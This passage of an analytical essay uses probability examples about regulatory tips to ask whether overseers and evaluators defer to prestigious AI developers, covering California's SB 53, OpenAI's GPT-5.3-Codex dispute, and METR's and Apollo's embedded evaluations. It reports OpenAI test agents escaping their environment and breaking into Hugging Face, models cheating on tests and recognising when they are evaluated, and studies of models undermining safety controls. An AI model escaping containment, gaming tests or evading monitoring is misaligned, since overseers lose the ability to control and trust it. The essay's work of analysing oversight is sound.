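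Now suppose the inspectors use only records that the company gives them. A company hiding a breach will usually hand over records that don't show it, so perhaps this inspection exposes only one breach in 20. Then 475 guilty companies pass along with the innocent ones, and a clean result reduces the chance of a breach only from 5% to 4.8%. If there has been a detailed tip, a clean result reduces the chance from 51% to 50%.

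Repeating a weak inspection, as the SEC did with Madoff, doesn't help much either, because the next team will probably believe the same misleading documents.

Inspections based on a company's own records are useful for finding careless mistakes that nobody tried to hide. These inspections may also show that a company is well organised, but that is weak evidence against a tip accusing it of falsifying its records.

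### When is a check worth its cost?

With a 17% chance of being right, a tip about a prestigious company is probably wrong, and an official who asks only whether to believe it will close the file. The official should instead check the tip if the chance of a breach, multiplied by the harm that a check would prevent if there is one, exceeds the cost of checking.

Suppose a breach would cause $10 million of harm and finding it now would prevent half of that, or $5 million. The table below gives invented costs for three possible checks. For simplicity, suppose each check would find a breach if there was one.

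| Check | Cost | Worth making if the chance of a breach is above |
|---|---|---|
| Request a record from an outside party | $5,000 | 0.1% |
| Make a short inspection | $50,000 | 1% |
| Open a full investigation | $500,000 | 10% |

If the chance of a breach is 17%, any of the three would be worth doing. An official who counted reputation twice would put the chance at 2%, too low to justify the full investigation, and would wrongly reject it. But even that official should request the outside record, because the request would be worth making at any chance above 1%, even if it would expose only one breach in ten.

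So double counting alone can't explain why an official would refuse to make an easy check when the possible harm is large. Even if the SEC's staff thought Madoff was very probably honest, they still had reason to send the letters they had drafted to outside parties, because sending a letter takes little effort and his clients had a lot of money at stake.

A quick check of the outside record also helps an official decide whether to open a full investigation. Suppose it would reveal a discrepancy in 80% of cases with a breach and, because of innocent errors, in 5% of cases without one. If the initial chance of a breach is 17%, a discrepancy would raise it to about 76%, and a matching record would lower it to about 4%. If the threshold for a full investigation is 10%, the official should open one only after a discrepancy.

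Overseers also have to weigh any harm a check might do to the company. News of an investigation can frighten customers and investors even if the company has done nothing wrong, and at 17% it is probably innocent. That is a good reason to begin with a discreet request for records.

### The case for letting the name decide

The best argument for deference is that an agency can't make even cheap checks on every tip. At $5,000 each, checking all 53,753 would cost about $270 million. Officials have to leave most tips alone, and checking an admired company leaves them less time for a worse one. If they can check only one of two equally detailed tips, the one about the ordinary company is the better choice on the invented figures, at 51% against 17%.

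That argument is right, but it only supports using reputation once. Suppose the other tip about an ordinary company is vague, and only twice as likely to arrive if the breach is real as if it isn't. It raises the chance of a breach from 5% to about 10%. The detailed tip about the prestigious company, at 17%, should now come first. But an official who counts reputation twice will put that tip at 2% and check the vague one instead. This mistake does more harm when staff are scarce, because the agency is less likely to return to the better tip later.

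Potential harm also matters. Prestigious companies are often large, and a breach at a large company can hurt many more people. In the comparison of two equally detailed tips, the tip about the prestigious company should be checked first if a breach there would do more than about three times as much harm as one at the other company. This assumes that the two checks cost the same and would prevent the same share of the harm.

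Officials have better ways to save time than relying on the target's name. In these examples, a target being prestigious rather than ordinary divides the odds of a breach by about five, while a detailed tip multiplies them by 20. An official with one minute would learn more by looking for checkable dates, documents and transactions. Agencies can also group repetitive messages by sender. Two people sent over a fifth of the tips the SEC received in fiscal 2025, and staff could sort most of those together without considering how famous the targets were. They would still need to check them for new, specific claims.

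The argument for deference is much stronger if prestigious companies are more honest than the example assumes. If only one in 1,000 has a serious breach, a tip that is 20 times more likely when the breach is real raises the chance of a breach to about 2%, without double counting. An outsider who saw an official reach that figure couldn't tell whether the official was deferring to the company or had good evidence that such breaches are very rare.

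An agency could estimate how often such tips are right by checking some of those it would normally drop. It could randomly select 200 detailed tips about prestigious companies that its staff had closed without checking, and request an outside record for each. About 34 of the tips would concern real breaches if such tips have a 17% chance of being right, and about four if the chance is 2%. The requests would cost $1 million at the invented price and would miss some breaches, but finding even half of them would probably be enough to distinguish between the two estimates. Without a sample like this, staff who never check admired companies will find nothing wrong with them, and may take that as proof that they were right not to check.

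## What happens today to a warning about a leading AI developer?

As of December 2026, someone who wants to warn the authorities about a leading AI developer can go to a state, a federal agency or the European Union. Most of the rules concern what the employer may do to the person who sends the warning, and far fewer concern what officials must do with it.

### Who can report, and who has to read it

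California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It bars developers from retaliating against employees who report safety risks or breaches of the law, according to the National Law Review, and large developers must run an anonymous internal channel for such reports. But it protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious incidents. An engineer on another team who sees a falsified test result would not be covered. Earlier drafts of the bill also covered contractors and unpaid advisers. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

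"Illusion" is probably too strong. An older California law already protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to a government agency. SB 53 makes it unlawful for a large developer to ignore its own published safety rules, so the engineer could often rely on the older law. The narrowing matters more for contractors, and for employees who see a danger but no breach of the law.

Employees who suffer retaliation can sue under SB 53, but a court can award them only an injunction and lawyers' fees, according to the legal blog Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025). The law offers no reward for reporting. An employee who thinks a developer has misled its investors could seek an SEC award instead, which gives insiders a financial reason to present a safety problem as a securities problem.

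California's Office of Emergency Services collects reports of serious incidents from developers and the public. Under SB 53, the office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's, so an outsider's report could go unread. The rule is the same for every developer, regardless of prestige.

Only the attorney general, not private citizens, can sue a developer for breaking SB 53, as the National Law Review explains. If the attorney general's staff set aside a sound warning, nobody else can take it to court under that law.

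In Europe, the AI Office opened an online whistleblower tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a developer can use it to send evidence confidentially and answer the Office's questions without giving their names. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation. This protection covers contractors, former staff and job applicants, so it is much wider than California's, though an employee in San Francisco might find it hard to use. The same EU rules require national authorities, but not the AI Office, to follow up on reports and tell the sender what they did, normally within three months.

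Congress has apparently still not passed a law to protect AI whistleblowers. Senator Charles Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors who report AI security weaknesses or violations. They could complain to the Department of Labor, then go to court, and win back their jobs with double back pay. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Even if it passed, it would deal only with retaliation and wouldn't require any official to investigate the warning itself.

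### The Midas Project and GPT-5.3-Codex

The best-documented warning about a developer's conduct came from outside the company. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Chief executive Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking those rules. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks and forbids misleading statements about compliance, so the group was also accusing OpenAI of breaking the law.

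The framework requires models with high cybersecurity risk to have special safeguards meant to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that it hadn't needed to use the extra safeguards. It had written in the safety report published with GPT-5.3-Codex that they were necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked this ability.

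An official could start with the wording of the framework, which takes almost no effort to check. If high cyber risk alone triggers the safeguards, the model's autonomy is irrelevant and OpenAI probably broke its rules. OpenAI said the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said the safety report was meant to clarify it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any doubt before releasing the model.

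The timing looks bad for OpenAI because a company that explains a rule in the same document that reports its compliance can choose whichever reading its product satisfies. But OpenAI's staff might have always understood the rule that way and worded it badly. Internal records from before the release would show which is true, and the attorney general has the power to demand them.

If the safeguards do depend on autonomy, the question is much harder. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to assess long-range autonomy and said it had relied on proxy tests, which measure something related to autonomy, and on the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. An official without technical staff would have to commission new tests or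 take the word of OpenAI's experts, and the company's scientific reputation could easily influence the decision.

Inspectors at Theranos could compare the laboratory's records with standards written for every laboratory, whereas SB 53 holds a developer to a document it wrote itself. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the duty as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. If a developer's promises are vague, it is harder to catch the developer breaking them, regardless of its prestige.

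Fortune asked the office of Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, about the allegation. A representative said the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including new ones on AI, but couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. Ten months later, Bonta has apparently not said publicly whether his office looked into the allegation.

The refusal to comment is uninformative, since the office would give the same answer whether or not it was investigating. The ten months are slightly more informative, because Bonta later sued OpenAI over a different matter within four months of the incident. If he had thought the Midas Project's case was as strong, he would probably have acted by now. He may have investigated and found no breach, or his staff may never have opened a file.

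### Warnings from people who left

Jacob Coxon, a British researcher who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, published a statement on X in early September 2026. A month later he told a New York City Council hearing that AI companies were "being extremely reckless given the stakes", according to AFP's *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (2026). He also said the companies don't know how to stop AI systems from pursuing objectives their developers never gave them. In September, *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reported that a researcher who had just quit Anthropic said the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all". A senior colleague publicly agreed.

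The city council listened to Coxon, but it has little power over how companies on the other side of the country train their models. No agency appears to have opened an investigation because of what he said. Prosecutors have made some use of such warnings. When Bonta sued OpenAI in November, his lawyers quoted current and former employees who feared a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

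The lack of an investigation isn't evidence of deference. In published testimony, Coxon discussed the whole industry and what its systems might do, but didn't name a falsified test or a log file that an official could request. The testimony therefore wasn't a credible warning in the sense used here, however well founded it may be. The companies also concede much of it, so an official who hears both sides doesn't have to choose whom to believe. For example, OpenAI's spokesperson has called misalignment, meaning AI systems acting against their developers' intentions, a challenge that every major lab has identified.

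Prestige may even have helped Coxon. Journalists and councillors presumably listened to him partly because he had worked at two of the world's most famous labs. A former employee of an unknown start-up might have received much less attention for saying the same things.

### Lawsuits, subpoenas and a letter from fifteen states

Officials acted much more forcefully in several other cases in 2026. Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses the company of deceptive practices and creating a public nuisance, and seeks to hold its CEO, Sam Altman, personally liable. Attorney General James Uthmeier said OpenAI had "ignored internal and external safety warnings", according to the Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman over allegations of marketing ChatGPT* (2026).

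Much of Florida's case is about OpenAI's efforts to look trustworthy. The complaint describes advertisements showing ChatGPT helping families, farmers and small businesses, and argues that the product is far less reliable than the ads suggest. It also cites a *New Yorker* article, based on interviews with more than 100 people, that questioned Altman's honesty. OpenAI's good reputation is therefore part of the alleged offence. This resembles the "halo tax" on admired employers in the discrimination trials that McDonnell and King studied.

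In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says it learned of this only when Hugging Face told it. On 3 August, fifteen state attorneys general led by the Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO. They asked OpenAI to stop that kind of test and to preserve its records, including any internal complaints about the safety of testing. They also demanded that OpenAI not punish staff for protected whistleblowing or for reporting harmful activities.

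The letter relied on public reporting, some of it based on insiders' accounts. People familiar with OpenAI's training practices had told Reuters that evaluations ran so fast and produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. Reporters had also learned that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests. An overseer with the power to demand records could have checked either claim before July, but it is unclear whether anyone had reported the claims to such an overseer.

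California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how closely it supervised such tests and failed to follow its own internal policies.

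OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If that is right, people who admired the company for disclosing the 27 would have had a poor basis for judging how much it had left out. OpenAI may have had a defensible reason for the difference, such as a narrower definition of an incident worth publishing.

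In the lawsuit, Bonta alleges that OpenAI responded to his subpoenas with publicly available information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). His lawyers wrote that "far more is required" and went to court, whereas the SEC's examiners accepted Madoff's own records and looked no further.

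OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The company said it takes misalignment seriously and will keep working with Bonta's office. The suit's claims are still allegations, which OpenAI can contest in court.

The fines could be small. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If a court counted only the 80 incidents against each defendant, the total would be $400,000, and OpenAI is worth over $850 billion, according to Florida's complaint. If the court counted every misled customer as a violation, the total would be far larger. Bonta also wants an order forcing OpenAI to change how it tests models, which would probably matter more than the fines.

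The FTC has subpoenaed Anthropic as well as OpenAI, so federal scrutiny extends beyond the company whose agents attacked Hugging Face. Cheng (2026) reports in *Rob Bonta* that Bonta has also said his team is "looking very closely" at both companies.

### Did prestige cause anyone to discount a warning?

None of these cases shows that officials discounted a warning because of a developer's prestige. The only one that might is the Midas Project's allegation, but nobody outside Bonta's office knows how his staff handled it. Several other explanations fit at least as well as prestige.

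The ambiguity of OpenAI's framework is the best explanation for inaction that doesn't involve the company's prestige. To win a case, Bonta would have to persuade a court that the framework meant what the Midas Project said it meant. A cautious lawyer could doubt that a court would agree without having any special respect for OpenAI.

The law was also only about six weeks old. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 didn't apply to the July attack, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, called this a mistake. One reason may be the law's definition of a reportable incident, which, according to Regulatory Oversight, includes a model deceptively bypassing its developer's controls only if this happens outside testing. Bonta brought his case under the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.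 The state is still deciding how to put SB 53 into practice, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that its choices will affect AI governance well beyond California.

A shortage of staff is a plausible explanation but can't be the only one. In February, Bonta was still building what he called an AI oversight, accountability and regulation programme, according to The Criterion AI, a blog reporting on a Reuters interview. But his office was already investigating Elon Musk's company xAI over sexual images its chatbot had made of people without their consent, and had sent it a cease-and-desist letter in January. With few staff, he may have chosen the case with obvious victims over a dispute about the wording of a safety plan.

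Politics could push officials either way. Most state attorneys general are elected, and 2026 was an election year. All fifteen who signed the August letter are Republicans, and Bonta is a Democrat, so suspicion of OpenAI crosses party lines. Taking on a famous company can win votes, so its fame gives it little protection. But Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that lobbying by technology companies had weakened SB 53 before it passed. If lobbying narrows a law enough, even officials who are willing to act will have little to enforce.

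Bonta's office spent a year and a half investigating OpenAI's plans to restructure, and the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) announced concessions that were supposed to ensure the company would prioritise safety. The Economic Security Project, whose California branch belongs to a coalition critical of OpenAI, has urged him to revisit that agreement. An official who has told the public that a company will put safety first may be slow to believe a warning that it hasn't, because the news would reflect badly on him. This reluctance would be closer to the British regulator's faith in its own register than to awe of a famous developer. If Bonta felt it, it didn't stop him from suing OpenAI a year later.

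The lawsuits don't prove that officials are immune to prestige, though. California's suit, the August letter and the xAI inquiry all followed harm that was already public. After the July attack, officials didn't have to weigh an employee's word against OpenAI's, because Hugging Face had its own records of the intrusion and OpenAI admitted the main facts. McDonnell and King's jurors were lenient while the facts were unclear and harsh once they were clear. An official who reacted the same way could set aside the Midas Project's allegation in February and sue OpenAI in November.

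A fair test of whether overseers defer to prestigious developers needs warnings that arrive before any visible harm, and very few of those are on the public record. It also needs a less prestigious company for comparison. SB 53 makes this difficult because only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to publish a framework and follow it, so the Midas Project could not have made the same complaint against an obscure start-up.

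### What the files would show

The best evidence would be Bonta's file on the Midas Project's allegation, if he has one. The steps his staff took before deciding matter more than the reason they gave, because officials can be wrong about their own motives.

| If the main cause was | The file would probably contain |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous wording | A legal analysis of the framework as it stood on the day of the release |
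| Shortage of staff | No analysis, and similar gaps in the files on less admired companies |
| Politics | Instructions or advice from senior officials about timing or publicity |
| Prestige | OpenAI's explanation, no attempt to test it, and tougher questions for less admired companies facing similar complaints |

The last row depends on a comparison between developers, because accepting one explanation without checking it could also be a sign of overwork. Large developers are all well known, but people admire some more than others. A researcher could take every detailed complaint about a large developer that the office received in 2026, remove those that followed a public scandal, and see which companies the staff asked for records.

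From 1 January 2027, SB 53 requires the attorney general to publish an annual report on the warnings his office has reviewed from protected employees. But the report will combine the warnings and leave out names, so it won't show whether staff treated one developer more gently than another. It also won't cover warnings from outside groups like the Midas Project.

OpenAI's drafts and messages from before February would show when its staff first read the framework as requiring both high cyber risk and long-range autonomy. If they adopted that reading only after the model reached the "high" category, the Midas Project's allegation was much stronger than OpenAI's reply suggested, and an official who closed the file without asking for those messages made a serious mistake.

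The internal complaints that the fifteen attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve might be the best evidence of prestige's effect. They could show whether employees worried about the testing before July, and interviews could then establish whether those employees considered going to the authorities. If some stayed silent because they expected officials to believe OpenAI over them, the company's prestige would have kept their warnings from reaching any overseer.

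## Can AI evaluators tell when a leading developer is wrong?

Private evaluators sometimes find that a famous developer's safety argument is weaker than it looks. METR (May 2026) reviewed part of a risk report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic based this partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR found that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much about the risk, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It concluded that the report didn't adequately support Anthropic's claim.

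METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because it had other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR needed expertise to find the flaws in Anthropic's argument, and separate evidence to judge whether the conclusion was true anyway. It also had to be independent enough to publish criticism of a company that gives it access.

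### Why most of the expertise is inside the developers

METR's staff are much better prepared than the inexperienced examiners the SEC sent to Madoff. They know how surveys about AI use go wrong, partly because METR's own earlier research showed how hard it is to get accurate answers. But they lack detailed knowledge of how a particular company trains and uses its models.

The knowledge needed to tell when a leading developer is wrong is hard to get outside the company. Only a few companies train frontier models, and their researchers learn by running large experiments and finding out why some of them fail. The companies keep much of what they learn secret because it would help competitors. Their staff can also use a new model long before the public can. An outsider who tests the released version can find out what it does, but not which earlier versions behaved badly or what the company changed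 in response.

Evaluators have to recruit from the same small pool of people as developers. Gyges (2026) points out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR pays non-profit salaries. A developer can also offer shares. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. The rule is sensible, but it presumably makes recruitment harder, because a researcher who left Anthropic to evaluate it would have to give up any shares. METR has about 35 employees, according to Gyges, and Anthropic has thousands.

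Evaluators also lack time and computing power, so they can be unable to run a test even when they know it would settle a question. In July, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting days to study a model before release instead of weeks. Researchers often shared a single connection to the model and quickly reached its usage limits. The chief executive of EquiStamp, an evaluation company, said a harder cybersecurity test would require his team to buy details of unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

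The models' behaviour also makes evaluation harder. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when someone is evaluating them. Developers have the same problem, but they can also look at how their staff use the model in ordinary work.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

Access has varied greatly between METR's reviews of Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 20 October 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal risk report, and the reviewers called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers said its feedback led to minor changes but didn't alter their conclusions.

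A veto can influence reviewers even if the company never uses it, because they have a reason to avoid provoking it. Nothing suggests that this happened here, and the lack of other evidence was probably a bigger limitation. Someone who reads only a company's report can find contradictions and overconfident conclusions, but not an incident that the company left out.

METR had far more to work with when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It published its findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the project. They studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, and held about 15 interviews.

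METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and said that 1.3 times or three times the earlier rate wouldn't have been surprising.

The access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, Anthropic's public risk report described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic added that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

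Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but readers couldn't have known how close the estimate was to two. This mattered because Anthropic's own safety rules include an early-warning threshold for this kind of risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Reading the public report more sceptically would not have been enough to reach that view.

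### What the public could see

Readers of METR's November assessment can't check most of the reasoning behind it. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is plausible and not only commercial, since speeding up AI research could make every developer's models more dangerous sooner. But a company with something to hide could give the same reason, and outsiders can't tell from the redacted text whether it is the real one.

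The evidence that survived is fairly weak on its own. It centres on an index of many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to METR's main analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that this result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. It falls to 1.4 if models from other developers are included. At 1.1, there would be hardly any acceleration. Someone who accepts METR's "about twice" is therefore partly trusting METR about evidence they can't see.

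METR was open about the redactions. It had the right to say when they affected its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. According to Brinsa, it also said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

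METR's access had limits too. Anthropic could decline individual requests, though it gave METR more than METR had expected. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's benchmark scores for them.

### Employee-like access, and OpenAI's narrower version

While METR was still working on that assessment, Anthropic announced a closer arrangement. Since October, six METR staff have had what Anthropic calls employee-like access. They use company equipment and internal tools and have a workspace in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive information, but it can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic also uses the biosecurity organisation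 SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

This arrangement may be most useful for letting the six find things they didn't know to ask for. An evaluator who has to request each document must already suspect that it exists. Someone who can search internal tools might notice a discussion of a failed test while looking for something else. They might also hear from employees who would hesitate to write to a regulator.

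Even with excellent evidence, the six might be able to publish very little of it if Anthropic used its right to redact as broadly as it did in November.

OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation has agreed the scope of its work with OpenAI, which can redact or delay what the organisation publishes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors, but argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the terms fall short of Sam Altman's promise in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access.

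Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is an example of a limited scope. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine their own safety controls or those of their successors. Their work covers training, evaluation and OpenAI's internal use of the models. But a team looking for misbehaviour by models could easily miss misreporting by the company, much as the SEC's examiners missed a Ponzi scheme while looking for front-running.

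OpenAI agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This matters because readers may take a short, favourable report as assurance that nothing is wrong, as Madoff's investors did with the SEC's examinations.

### Apollo's case for working inside

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that this is too late and too narrow. A model can do harm while the developer is still testing it or using it internally, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and testing the model reveals little about them. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

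Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but the Hugging Face attack is strong evidence for the first point regardless. METR has also used inside access to find weaknesses in how developers monitor their AI agents.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedding evaluators within a developer may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims made by the developer.

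Embedded evaluators would be particularly well suited to questions about a company's conduct. For example, an embedded evaluator whose scope included OpenAI's incident records could have compared them with the incidents OpenAI had disclosed, and asked about the difference before California's investigators did.

### Is METR independent enough?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators in September, giving METR as an example and citing the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied that METR couldn't be a meaningful check on Anthropic. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its terms, but most of the objections still apply.

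Gyges considers METR's personal ties to AI companies its most serious conflict of interest. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

Gyges's second objection is about money. METR refuses cash from developers but accepts free tokens, the units in which developers sell use of their models. Gyges thinks these tokens are worth millions of dollars. METR says on its website that it uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. Gyges also points to a $10 million grant METR received from a programme at RAND, a research organisation. The programme's money came from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI non-profits whose own main donors are investors in Anthropic. Gyges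 suspects that Coefficient intended the grant for METR but admits having no proof.

Gyges also argues that METR is far too small to keep track of a company with thousands of employees, and that Anthropic can take away any power METR has. Anthropic could end METR's access, whereas a bank can't throw out its supervisors.

METR's published record is the best answer to this question. In May it said an Anthropic report didn't support its own conclusion, and in November it said Anthropic had plausibly crossed a threshold that Anthropic didn't think it had crossed. It also told readers that Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence. METR would be unlikely to have published any of this if it simply wanted to please the company.

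However, the record is less reassuring than it looks, partly because METR agreed with Anthropic in both reviews that the risk of catastrophe was low. METR has criticised the company's evidence and wording, but neither review could have forced Anthropic to withdraw or delay a model. Nobody knows whether METR would publish a conclusion that might cost Anthropic billions of dollars. The public record also omits any criticism METR decided not to make.

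A small team can test a few important claims if it can choose which ones, even though it can't watch the whole company. METR's November assessment needed the equivalent of only two and a half full-time people, and it found an important difference between the public and private accounts of one risk.

It is harder to know how much the threat of losing access matters. Companies give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side," Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios. Anthropic has promised embedded evaluation and announced METR's role, so expelling METR after a critical report would probably damage its reputation, which gives METR some protection. But a developer could also answer requests slowly or decline a few, and few outsiders would notice.

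Social ties may be the hardest problem to solve. They could make evaluators too willing to believe people they know and like, even if nobody is thinking about money or careers. The field is small, and many of the people who know enough to evaluate a frontier developer probably have friends at one. An overseer that excluded them all would be more independent but less expert. It would lose less expertise if it only kept evaluators away from their close friends' work, but even that might be difficult in a small organisation.

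The bank precedent is also weaker than either Amodei or Gyges assumes. The government examiners assigned to Wells Fargo had legal powers, and they still took the bank's word about its whistleblowers. Legal power would let METR demand records, but its staff would still have to want to read them.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that more than 100 people signed in September, sets a less demanding standard than Gyges's. It says that evaluators shouldn't belong to a frontier developer, do other significant business with one, or accept rewards that depend on their findings. METR appears to meet those conditions. The signatories also ask developers to embed several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. This could help counter the influence of social ties, provided the other evaluators don't belong to the same circle of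 friends.

### When the only evidence is the developer's word

An evaluator can start relying on a developer's reputation without deciding to. Suppose a safety report states that staff ran every test on the released version of a model. The evaluator can check that the statement is consistent with the rest of the report, but not that it is true. To reach a conclusion, the evaluator has to estimate how likely the developer is to be wrong, and it has to base that estimate mainly on the developer's reputation.

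Suppose, for illustration, that the evaluator thinks there is a 2% chance that a famous developer ran at least a tenth of its tests on an earlier version, and a 20% chance that an unknown developer did. Two identical reports would then leave the evaluator ten times as worried about the unknown developer. Those estimates might be fair if they come from past checks, but the evaluator has learned almost nothing from the reports.

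Suppose the evaluator can pick 50 logs at random from several thousand tests. If a tenth of the tests used the earlier version, the chance that all 50 logs would show the correct version is only about 0.5%.

| | Famous developer | Unknown developer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the problem, from the report alone | 2% | 20% |
| After 50 correct logs | about 0.01% | about 0.13% |
| After one log from the earlier version | The claim is false | The claim is false |

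The developer's reputation matters little when the evaluator can read the logs, but the evaluator must choose which ones to read. If the developer picks the 50 logs, the evaluator is again relying on the developer's honesty, like the SEC examiners who got central share records from Madoff himself. Even if the logs are chosen at random, the developer produced them and could have falsified them, though falsifying thousands of logs is much harder than writing one misleading sentence.

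Real reviews fall between these two situations. In a 2025 pilot, METR asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming assumptions that METR's assessment depended on. The checklist was useful because someone at Anthropic had to consider each assumption, and a false answer would be harder to excuse than a vague passage in a report. But METR still had to rely on Anthropic's word, and it couldn't publish the answers at the time.

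| Arrangement | What the evaluators could use | What they still had to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | The internal risk report | Most of the facts in that report |
| METR's November assessment of Anthropic | Internal data, the private risk report and interviews | That the data were complete, and the scores of unreleased models |
| METR's embedded staff at Anthropic | Employee-like access | Anything the access doesn't reach |
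| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI | Access within an agreed scope | Anything outside that scope |

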